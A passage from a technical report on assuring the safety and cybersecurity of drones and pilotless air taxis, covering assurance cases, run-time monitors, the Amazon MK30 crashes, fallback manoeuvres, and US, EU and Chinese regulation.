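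In *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, American researchers see great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance but also find it unclear how to certify them with confidence. Manufacturers want compatible rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that learned components could help aircraft see in poor visibility, which conventional methods cannot easily do.

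### A sample assurance case for one route

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can cover attacks without an estimate of how often they will happen, because the operator assumes that someone will attempt one and argues that the attempt is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Suppose an operator wants to fly a two-seat pilotless air taxi between two pads eight kilometres apart, across a city. The main claim might be: "On this route, by day and in winds below the stated limit, no single failure and no listed attack will stop the aircraft from landing safely at a prepared site." Six smaller claims support it.

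| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance failures stay within the limits | Failure analysis, component tests, at least 300 hours of flight testing | Shared causes that the analysis missed |
| 2. The aircraft detects false satellite signals before it leaves its corridor | Test flights under simulated jamming and slow drift | Attacks unlike those tested |
| 3. No single person, key or supplier can send a dangerous command or update | Attempted break-ins by outside testers, two-person approval, staged releases | Two insiders working together |
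| 4. The aircraft will not land on an occupied pad | Image tests with and without attacks, plus a lidar check | Errors common to both sensors |
| 5. If any protection fails, the aircraft can still reach a prepared site | Flights with each component disabled in turn | The emergency system may rely on the same false data |
| 6. The other five claims remain true in service | Flight records, alarm thresholds, a review after every update | Slow changes that no threshold catches |

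Each piece of evidence supports only a limited claim. For claim 2, suppose the aircraft detects a certain kind of drift in all 59 test flights. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, the operator can state with 95% confidence that the aircraft will miss fewer than one such attack in 20. To claim fewer than one in 100, the operator would need 299 successes in a row. Neither result would apply to kinds of drift that the testers didn't try.

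For claim 4, the lidar check should be able to block a landing independently of the detector. Ghazanfari and colleagues list geometric comparison of lidar and camera data among the defences for eVTOLs. The operator would also have to test in rain, glare and dust, which can degrade both sensors on the same day.

Claim 5 is probably the weakest, because the other claims depend on it whenever their own evidence is insufficient. After a slow spoofing attack, the aircraft may have no reliable position from which to find an emergency site. Even with a correct starting point, the one-degree tilt error from the London example would put its position estimate off by 50 metres after about 24 seconds, during which it would fly about 870 metres at 130 kilometres an hour.

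If the landing camera can correct at most 50 metres of error, every point on the route must be within 870 metres of a landing site. That requires at least four emergency sites between the pads, even if the aircraft could turn round instantly. Visual tracking would allow fewer sites, but the operator would then have to defend the camera too. A simple monitor that takes over when complex software goes wrong could also strengthen claim 5, as long as the monitor doesn't use the same corrupted position data.

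A good reason to write the safety case is to find out before the first passenger flight whether the route lacks landing sites, which certificates for the motors, receiver and software might never show.

### Critics of assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that its aircraft is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could hurt someone.

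A British military accident is strong evidence for this criticism. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", partly because it had flown for decades. A company could easily make the same mistake after 5,000 uneventful flights.

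Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have helped to develop the method, want each case to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and the response to each. These changes are useful, but a team can still leave out the doubts it doesn't know how to answer. For a pilotless air taxi, the regulator should give the job of finding defeaters to outside attackers who gain nothing from the approval.

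Another criticism is false precision. Suppose the operator is 95% confident in each of the six claims. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, but depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The original 95% may itself be only an expert's impression. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can give implausible results.

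Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a case doesn't need an overall number. It can use statistics where there are enough trials, as with the 59 test flights, and words elsewhere. Replacing the case with a checklist wouldn't remove the guesswork either, because a regulator would still have to judge whether the checklist covers a new kind of aircraft. These replies seem right, though neither side has much controlled evidence on which approach prevents more accidents.

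Attackers can use a detailed safety case to find the weakest defences, but keeping the whole document secret would also prevent useful criticism. An operator could publish the claims, the assumptions and the types of attack it tested, and show the detection thresholds and remaining weaknesses only to the regulator and independent reviewers.

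## Designs that keep a compromised aircraft safe

Some attacks will succeed despite an operator's precautions, and the aircraft's design then largely determines whether anyone gets hurt. This was also the weakest point of the sample assurance case.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance pairs complex software that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple monitor that can overrule it. Many times a second, the aircraft repeats four steps:

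1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the aircraft a moment later.
3. Starting from that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
4. If the whole manoeuvre would stay within the limits, the aircraft carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a simple backup controller takes over.

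Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express this as a switching condition. The aircraft carries out a proposed action u only if, with x′ = F(x, u):

φ(i, x′) ∈ A for every step i from 0 to N − 1, and φ(N, x′) ∈ B

Here x is the aircraft's current state, including its position and speed, F predicts the next state, and φ(i, x′) is the state after i steps of the backup manoeuvre. A contains every state within the limits. B contains states in which the aircraft can safely remain, such as hovering inside its corridor. The monitor accepts an action only if the aircraft would still have a safe backup manoeuvre afterwards, so if it rejects the next action, the aircraft can use the manoeuvre checked at the previous step.

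Suppose a parcel drone is flying at 60 kilometres an hour towards a geofence, a boundary stored in its software, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = v² / 2a = 16.7² / (2 × 3) ≈ 46 metres

If the monitor runs ten times a second, the drone covers 1.7 metres between checks, so the backup controller has to take over about 48 metres before the boundary. The monitor needs only this arithmetic, however complicated the software that chose the route. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again each time someone retrains the network, which would speed up the slow approval of updates. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

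The standard for this approach is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. Its active edition (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", which checks requirements and code and works poorly for neural networks. ASTM also intends it for off-the-shelf products that weren't developed to aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing staff, have explained the reasons for the revision. Their involvement suggests that regulators and manufacturers take the method seriously, though following the standard doesn't guarantee approval.

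An aircraft may need several backup manoeuvres, and these can conflict. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. That is usually the right choice over a city, but an attacker who fakes an obstacle could exploit this rule to force a drone out of its corridor.

### Results from fighter jets

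The best flight evidence comes from a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes control gradually instead of switching all at once:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h is the closest that the predicted backup path comes to any limit, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. λ is close to zero far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at a limit, where the backup controller has full control.

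In September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on height, location and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed between its height limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside the geofence. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but with so few tests, the failure rate in similar tests could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit, which air taxi passengers would dislike.

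An earlier system, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, saved a student pilot's life in May 2016. The pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That system's designers ranked preventing collisions last among three aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off for pilotless aircraft, where a monitor can be so cautious that it interrupts too many flights or so lax that it misses real danger.

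### A monitor with false data

The switching condition uses x, the aircraft's estimate of its own state, and the guarantee fails if x is wrong. Suppose a false satellite signal makes the parcel drone appear 50 metres further from the geofence than it is. The monitor still orders the drone to brake when the apparent distance is 48 metres, but by then the drone is already 2 metres past the boundary and will stop almost 50 metres beyond it. The F-16 tests don't address this problem, because they tested bad pilot commands with accurate sensor data.

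One remedy is to add the largest plausible position error to the stopping distance. With a 50-metre allowance, the monitor would intervene 98 metres before the boundary, which could make a narrow city corridor unusable. A better remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, which works well for limits the aircraft can measure without outside signals, such as tilt, descent speed or distance to a wall. A geofence is harder to enforce because it requires knowing the aircraft's absolute position.

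The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system checks whether its data sources are working and doesn't intervene if one has failed. This is sensible when a pilot is on board and can still avoid the ground. A pilotless aircraft needs either another working monitor or a manoeuvre that doesn't use the suspect data.

The monitor also needs protection from the software it supervises. If both run on the same processor, an attacker who takes over the main controller may be able to switch the monitor off. Running the monitor on a separate, small computer that accepts no updates in flight makes it much harder to reach.

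### Why a second channel may add little

Shared causes undermine backup sensors just as they did the air taxi's two computers. Two channels for measuring height that each fail once in 10,000 flights would fail together once in 100 million flights if they were independent. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a faulty update. Engineers call this share β (unrelated to the β in the F-16 formula):

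chance that both fail ≈ β × 10⁻⁴ + [(1 − β) × 10⁻⁴]² = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.98 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Both channels now fail together about once in a million flights, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third channel of the same kind would barely help if the shared cause affected it too. Reducing β from 1% to 0.1% would make a double failure nearly ten times rarer, so adding a different type of sensor usually helps more than adding another copy.

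An attacker looks for a weakness that redundant systems share, so in such an attack β, the fraction of failures that disable all of them together, is effectively 100%. Designers should therefore ask what a single false signal, stolen key or bad update could disable at once, and not rely on a value of β from maintenance records.

### The Amazon crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, without hurting anyone. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to land when its software stopped all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second drone's software did the same at 183 feet. Without air resistance, the first drone would have hit the ground at about 130 kilometres an hour.

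The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the agency also said the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The investigators therefore confirm that the software acted on a false altitude and shut down the motors.

The role of rain is less certain. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the update made the lidar more easily confused by rain and that the drones were flying in a light drizzle. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the final NTSB report recorded no rain in the area that day. Whether it rained matters for repairing the lidar, but in either case the software stopped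 the motors because of a wrong height reading.

The MK30 lacked an independent check that it was on the ground. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that moved when they touched something. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if at least two of three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, indicated one. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. In the air, neither prong would have registered contact, so the MK27's rule would probably have kept the motors running despite the false lidar reading.

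If each of the three sensors independently gave a false "landed" signal once in 10,000 flights, at least two would do so on the same flight about once in 33 million flights. The real rate would be higher because mud or ice could jam both prongs, but it would still be far lower than with the lidar alone.

An Amazon spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. She said Amazon had found other ways to do what the prongs did, and now used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. Using several inputs is the right kind of repair, but she declined to explain how the system works, so outsiders can't judge how independent the inputs are.

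A drone doesn't need prongs to check whether it has landed. At 66 metres, air pressure is about 8 hectopascals lower than on the ground, a difference that even a cheap barometer can detect. The software could also reduce thrust slightly before stopping the motors and check whether the drone sinks, which would show that it is still in the air. The run-time rule would stop the motors only if the lidar, the barometer and this thrust test all indicate a landing. If they disagree, the motors keep turning, which is dangerous to anyone nearby but much less so than a fall from 66 metres.

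No attacker was involved in the crashes, but someone who could falsify the lidar readings of a drone with this flaw might have brought it down in the same way. Ghazanfari and colleagues list degraded height measurements among the effects of attacks on lidar and radar, and the defences they suggest include voting between redundant sensors.

Two more MK30s crashed on 1 October 2025, this time during commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the investigators' records, gives the timeline. A ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 a.m. and found none. Workers raised a crane between 7:30 and 8:00. A drone hit the crane at 9:49. A second drone left the depot more than seven minutes later and hit it too, at about 9:58.

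Every flight that morning relied on the same outdated information from the twice-daily scan, which made the scan a common cause of the collisions. The drones' obstacle sensors should have provided a second check. A month earlier, *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a noise study for the FAA, had described the aircraft's "detect and avoid" technology and called it "independently safe". The factual record doesn't explain why the sensors failed to prevent the collisions. A simple rule stopping departures when a drone disappeared would probably have saved the second aircraft.

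### Hovering, returning, landing and parachutes

Amazon calls its emergency landing a "safe contingent landing". The drone switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and descends. FLYING lists bad weather, obstacles, air traffic and multiple system failures among the triggers. In November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable after a delivery and then made such a landing (FOX Business, *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). Nobody was hurt.

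In an earlier test, in February 2025, an Amazon employee flew an ordinary drone above an MK30 hovering over a delivery site, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 detected the drone and descended, hitting a cart that the testers had placed below. After coming to rest, the MK30 made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The test shows that someone with an ordinary drone could deliberately force this type of aircraft down, and that avoiding one obstacle can make the aircraft hit another.

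| Fallback | Parcel drone | Air taxi over a city | How an attacker could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Useful for a few minutes if it can hold its place | Gives the supervisor time, but uses energy needed to reach another pad | Jam the command link or block the pad |
| Return | Reasonable early in a flight | Leads to a known pad, if the position estimate is sound | Jam the link or send a false closure |
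| Land at once | Acceptable on empty ground, dangerous over a road | Needs a large clear area, so rarely safe away from a prepared site | Fly another drone nearby or create a false obstacle |
| Parachute | Works without motors or a position estimate | Last resort, because a heavy aircraft comes down wherever the wind takes it | Forge a release command or deceive an automatic trigger |

Waiting is only safe if the aircraft keeps enough energy for the next option:

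longest wait = (usable energy − energy to reach another site and land) / hover power

An earlier version of the Matternet M2, the drone on the London hospital route, had a 756 watt-hour battery. If it used 2 kilowatts in a hover, a full battery would last about 23 minutes. That leaves a comfortable reserve on a four-minute flight, but an attacker could keep jamming until the battery ran out.

An air taxi has less room for delay. Suppose five arrive at a blocked pad with ten minutes of power left, and each needs three minutes to reach a second pad and land. Each can wait seven minutes. If the second pad can accept one aircraft every two minutes, the fifth has to wait eight minutes and runs out of power before it lands. An operator should therefore limit how many aircraft are in the air according to the spare pads available as well as the space on the route.

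A parachute reduces the force of a crash but removes control over where it happens. Suppose a 13-kilogram drone descends from 90 metres under a parachute at 5 metres a second. It would hit the ground with about 160 joules of energy, compared with about 11,500 in free fall. The descent would take 18 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres a second would carry the drone 144 metres sideways. A 620-kilogram air taxi descending under a parachute at 6 metres a second would still hit with about 11,200 joules, nearly as much as the small drone in free fall.

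Parachutes also fail. In 2019 an M2 crashed in Zurich after the line to its open parachute broke. The Swiss Transportation Investigation Safety Board's *Final Report SUI-9903* records that kindergarten children and two teachers were about 50 metres from the crash site and heard no warning signal.

The best fallback depends on which data the aircraft can still trust and which parts still work. A drone with a bad position estimate but a working camera can look for empty ground to land on, while one with no working motors can only use a parachute. A single outside signal should never be enough to trigger the most drastic options. For example, if software opens the parachute whenever the satellite position is outside the geofence, a spoofer can bring the aircraft down by faking that position. A trigger that requires both a rapid fall and a loss of motor control would be much harder to set off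 from the ground.

### The cost of a false alarm

Intrusion detection software looks for signs of an attack, such as unexpected commands or sensors that disagree. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing this work between the drone and computers on the ground. The drone makes light checks on its own motion and navigation data, because it has little computing power or energy to spare, while the ground computers compare data from the whole fleet. A drone's movement can cause false alarms, but comparing reports from several drones can reduce them.

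An alarm is only useful if the response does less harm than the attack. If landing ends the danger from the attack, an emergency landing is worthwhile when:

p × (chance that flying on under attack hurts someone) > chance that the landing hurts someone

Suppose flying on would hurt someone in one attack out of ten, and an emergency landing would hurt someone once in 500 times. Landing then makes sense only if the chance that the alarm is real is above 2%.

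If an operator runs 1,000 flights a day and faces one attack a year, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of flights would produce 3,650 false alarms a year. The probability p that an alarm is real would then be about 0.025%. Landing after every alarm would cause about seven injuries a year and prevent about one injury every eleven years.

If the drone landed only when two independent detectors of this quality agreed, there would be about 37 false alarms a year. The pair would catch 81% of attacks, and p would rise to 2.2%, just enough to justify landing. Much of this benefit would be lost if the same gust of wind could disturb both detectors. After a single alarm, the drone should do something less disruptive than landing, such as slowing down, ignoring the suspect sensor or asking the supervisor to check.

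### Attack testing and recovery

Independent testers should attack the fallbacks as well as the normal controls. They should follow the example of the F-16 pilot, who kept changing his inputs to find a way past the monitor. For a pilotless aircraft, testers should also falsify what the monitor receives. With six inputs (satellites, barometer, lidar, camera, command link and stored map), there are six single inputs and 15 pairs to corrupt. Testing all 21 during take-off, cruise and landing gives 63 cases. Running each case 59 times, enough to show a failure rate below 5% if none fails, takes 3,717 runs. Most would have to be simulations, with real flights for the cases that look worst.

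The December crashes partly show that testing worked, since Amazon found a dangerous software update at a closed range rather than during customer deliveries. But the second drone should not have been flying with the same software four minutes after the first one crashed. Test plans and commercial services both need a rule for when to stop flights.

After an incident, the operator must first identify which other aircraft share the cause. A crane in the flight path affects one route, while a bad update affects every aircraft that has installed it. The operator should stop departures of the affected aircraft, land those already flying, and copy their logs before anyone resets the aircraft. If an attacker may have stolen keys, the operator must replace them before reinstalling clean software, or the attacker can use them to get back in.

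The aircraft also needs a rule for when the complex controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an "unlatched" system, which returns control as soon as the danger passes, from a "latched" one, which returns it only once a separate condition is met. An unlatched system suits a brief gust, but after a suspected attack it could return control to compromised software. In that case, the backup controller should keep control until the aircraft has landed and a person has inspected it.

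Returning a grounded fleet to service can take months. Amazon paused its commercial drone flights in January 2025 and said the main reason was that dust could disturb the height sensors. The FAA approved Amazon's changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. During such a pause, a shop can send parcels by van, but a hospital that depends on drones for urgent blood samples needs to keep couriers available, even though they are much slower.

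## What regulators require in the United States, Europe and China

An operator's duty to protect its flights from attackers depends on how much the aircraft weighs, whether it carries people and where it flies. In the United States, the duty also depends on a drone rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 and has not yet finalized.

| Service | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
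| Parcel drone beyond the operator's sight | In force: waivers and exemptions. Proposed: Part 108 | In force: an authorisation, usually based on a SORA risk assessment | In force: a product standard for small drones and an operating certificate |
| Traffic service provider | Proposed: Part 146 | In force: Part-IS | In force: a national platform run by the regulator |
| Air taxi with a pilot | In force: aircraft certification and a charter operator's certificate | In force: eVTOL operating rules and Part-IS | In force: certification model by model |
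| Air taxi without a pilot | No general operating rules | Left to later rules | In force: special conditions for one model and an operating certificate |

### Parts 108 and 146 in the United States

An American company that wants to fly drones beyond the operator's sight currently needs individual permission. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights by December 2025. Applicants must explain how their drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, but they have no general duty to run a cybersecurity programme. According to the American law firm Crowell & Moring, a proposed rule would create the first such duties for these flights.

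Part 108 would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms) and flying no higher than 400 feet. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists deliveries, farming, surveying, public safety, recreation and test flights among the permitted uses, but not carrying passengers. The EH216-S, at about 620 kilograms, would be too heavy even if it carried only cargo.

Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate, which involves a fuller FAA review. Both kinds of operator would have to write a cybersecurity policy that explains how they:

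- protect their software, hardware and networks from unauthorised access;
- limit employees' access to what their jobs require, and cancel it when they leave;
- prepare for attacks, respond to them and limit the damage.

Companies would have to review the policy every year. The FAA would set the goals and let each company choose how to meet them. Crowell & Moring warns that this leaves "risky room for interpretation". It does, but a fixed list of controls would soon be out of date, and a four-person crop-spraying company doesn't need the same controls as Amazon.

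According to the FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), applicants for certificates, but not permits, would have to include a communication risk assessment and a safety management system in their applications. Permit holders would still need a procedure for losing the command link, but nobody would routinely check whether they had considered forged commands.

A manufacturer would sign a declaration that its drone meets the requirements, name the cybersecurity standard it used, and promise to correct safety problems after sale. The FAA could demand access to the manufacturer's factory and test data, but the declaration would not require anyone outside the company to test the drone's resistance to attack.

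Part 146 would apply to traffic service providers, which the FAA calls automated data service providers. A provider would need a certificate for the organisation and then a separate authorisation for each service. It would also need a cybersecurity policy much like an operator's, and would have to show that its service authenticates the data it exchanges and lets others verify later who sent it. The last requirement would fill the gap in proof of origin that Ghazanfari and colleagues found in the FAA's existing specifications.

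Lint, a former FAA manager who now works for SkyGrid, argues that Part 108 cannot work without Part 146 because drones need certified data from outside sources. His employer would gain from such certification. He points to 8,000 overlapping delivery flights that competitors Flytrex and Wing made in Texas without conflicts. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a conflict rate as high as one in about 2,700 flights, and it doesn't show how the shared system would handle a false flight plan from a stolen account. Both points are reasons to certify the providers. Beard (2025) reports in *Pipeline sector urges FAA to set cyber safeguards for traffic management systems* that pipeline and chemical companies also want mandatory safeguards, because the providers hold data on flight paths near the companies' sites.

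### Staff vetting and the TSA

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would vet staff by checking watchlists, immigration status and criminal history. Crowell & Moring's *Securing the Skies* (2025) explains that this covers operations supervisors, the flight coordinators who watch the drones, and anyone with unescorted access to the aircraft, its cargo or its controls. The TSA estimates that vetting would require a $244 fee and an hour and a half of working time per person.

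These checks should stop some people with a known record, but they would not have identified the Germanwings co-pilot, and they do little to guard against an honest employee who later comes under pressure. Requiring two people to approve dangerous commands would be a useful addition because it protects against both.

Parcel companies would also need a security programme approved by the TSA, which might include cargo screening, controlled access to the drones and a named security coordinator. In September the TSA announced technical meetings to develop model programmes, but these will take place only after the final rules appear (Ryan, 2026, *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions*). Participants must sign nondisclosure agreements, and the TSA will generally admit no more than two people from each organisation. Secrecy makes sense for screening thresholds, but operators will be committed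 to a rule before they know what one of its most expensive parts requires. The National Business Aviation Association asked the TSA to withdraw its part of the proposed rules and start a separate rulemaking based on risk (Aviation View, 2025).

### Right of way and a missed deadline

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, but the agency missed the deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that on 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

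The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative, taking off or landing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that controlled airspace and over those densely populated areas.

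The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the question for two weeks in January, reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this idea. The crop-spraying industry objected strongly. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The pilots' association AOPA wants drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. Some drone makers reply that the necessary sensors are too expensive and unproven, and would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters.

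*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, makes the best criticism of the proposal. The number of people on the ground determines how much harm a falling drone might do, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are flying low. Crop-spraying aircraft, for example, fly low over nearly empty fields, where the proposal would require the least of a drone's sensors.

Letting priority depend on a broadcast also creates a security problem. ADS-B positions come from GPS, so under the proposed rule an aircraft whose GPS is jammed, like the air ambulance in New Mexico, could lose its priority over a drone just when its crew was busiest. An attacker could also force drones to give way by broadcasting signals for aircraft that don't exist, since drones would have to yield to anything that broadcasts. The January notice asked whether transmitters should warn pilots when they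 stop working, which would help with jamming but not with fake aircraft.

GAO found that most existing waivers rely on receiving ADS-B. The FAA wants a new technology that would let drones and other aircraft exchange messages with each other, but it has not set clear roles or technical milestones for developing it. GAO recommended that it set them, and the Department of Transportation agreed, but the recommendation remains open. The FAA must produce a plan for the future airspace by May 2027. Building sender verification into a new two-way system is much easier than adding it to ADS-B, but GAO didn't mention verification in its recommendation.

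### American rules for air taxis

Since Part 108 does not cover passenger flights, air taxis come under the rules for conventional aircraft. The FAA certifies the design, a separate rule from 2024 covers pilot training and operations for this class of aircraft, and a company selling seats needs the same kind of certificate as a charter airline. These rules are written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so a company such as Wisk, whose air taxi has no cockpit, will need new rules or exemptions.

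The FAA addresses cybersecurity mainly when it approves an aircraft's design. It has set security conditions for individual designs since 2009, and the FAA (2024) proposed making this practice a permanent part of its regulations. Those regulations would cover large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, so the FAA would still have to set security conditions for air taxis separately.

The TSA's main programme for charter operators applies to aircraft above 12,500 pounds, and the American air taxis now flying are much lighter. If the drone rule takes effect as proposed, a company might need a TSA-approved programme to deliver food by drone but not to fly four people in an air taxi from a small heliport.

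### Europe's Part-IS and SORA

The European Union's information-security rules for aviation organisations, known as Part-IS, have applied to makers of certified aircraft since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and drone traffic providers since February 2026. Each organisation must identify the systems and data through which an attack could threaten safety, reduce the unacceptable risks, and be able to detect and recover from attacks. It must also check its contractors and the trustworthiness of staff with access to those systems and data. If it finds an incident or weakness that could seriously threaten safety, it must notify its authority as soon as it knows and send a report within 72 hours.

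The European rules for traffic providers are already law, while Part 146 is a proposal. But most companies that fly delivery drones are not on the Part-IS list. They fall into the EU's "specific" category, where a national authority approves each kind of operation. EU law requires them to take measures against "unlawful interference and unauthorised access" but does not specify which measures.

To get approval, an operator normally uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA gives each operation a ground score, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and an air score for the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A table combines the two scores into a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence.

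Suppose a drone between one and three metres wide flies over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. It starts with a ground score of 7. The operator can subtract 1 if buildings shelter most people, and 2 for a thoroughly tested parachute:

7 − 1 − 2 = 4

Combined with a low air score, this gives level III, where the operator can support many of its claims with its own declarations. If the final ground score is above 7, SORA no longer applies and the operation needs full certification.

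This calculation does not consider how attractive the flight is to an attacker. A drone carrying opioids to a pharmacy gets the same level as one carrying sandwiches along the same route. SORA does limit some of the damage by requiring the operator to show that failures, including those of outside services, are unlikely to carry the drone out of its approved area. JARUS has also written a cybersecurity supplement that links security measures to SORA's existing safety objectives, but this guidance is not legally binding.

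The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general product law, fills part of the gap for manufacturers. Since September 2026, it has required makers of connected products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in one of them. The Act exempts aircraft that already have an aviation certificate, so it matters mostly for smaller drones. Its main design requirements apply from December 2027.

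In 2024 the EU adopted operating rules for air taxis to go with the EASA certification standards described earlier. The rules cover only eVTOLs with a pilot on board. Operators need an air operator certificate, which also brings them under Part-IS. Although the EH216-S is certified in China, EASA would have to approve its design, and the EU would need rules for passenger flights without a pilot, before the aircraft could carry paying passengers in Paris.

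### China's conditions for the EH216-S

China has gone furthest in approving passenger flights without a pilot, one model at a time. EHang applied for a type certificate for its EH216-S around the start of 2021. In February 2022 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued special conditions for the model, because existing rules had not been written for such an aircraft. The conditions cover, among other things, the structure, power system, onboard equipment, data link and ground control station. The CAAC approved the design in October 2023 and later licensed two operators, Hey Airlines in Hefei and an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou.

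Their certificates allow sightseeing flights from named sites, but selling tickets to the public requires further approval. This gradual approach improves safety because a short loop over a park exposes few people to risk and the regulator can stop it easily.

Less is public about security. The CAAC is known to have set requirements for the data link and the ground station, but there is no public information on which attacks EHang tested, how its aircraft responded to false satellite signals, or what weaknesses the regulator accepted. EASA also keeps each manufacturer's test results confidential, but it publishes much of the detailed guidance on how an eVTOL maker can show that it meets the rules. There seems to be no comparable Chinese guidance for pilotless air taxis, so a foreign regulator considering the EH216-S would have to ask EHang for the evidence and probably repeat some of the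 tests.

China's mandatory standard for drones up to 25 kilograms, GB 42590-2023, has been in force since June 2024. It lists 17 kinds of requirement, including geofences, remote identification, emergency responses and protection of the data link. Operators of all but the smallest drones also need a certificate, and flights are reported to a national platform. The United States has only proposed a minimum product standard of this kind. However, China's requirement to protect the data link doesn't necessarily protect the satellite receiver.

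### A false position signal under each system

Suppose a false satellite signal slowly moves a delivery drone 50 metres off its route over a city. The supervisor's map looks normal. After two minutes, the drone's camera images don't match its satellite position, so it lands in an empty car park without hurting anyone.

| Duty | United States, if the proposal takes effect | European Union | China |
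|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Maker and operator, through general cybersecurity duties | Operator, through measures against interference | Maker, through the product standard, and operator |
| Detect | No clear duty for this kind of attack | No clear duty for this kind of attack | No clear duty for this kind of attack |
| Report | Operator to the FAA | Operator to the national authority, if the event is reportable | Operator to the CAAC |
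| Learn | Maker corrects hazards, and the FAA holds the reports | Operator analyses a reported event, and the authority follows it up | Mainly the CAAC and the maker |

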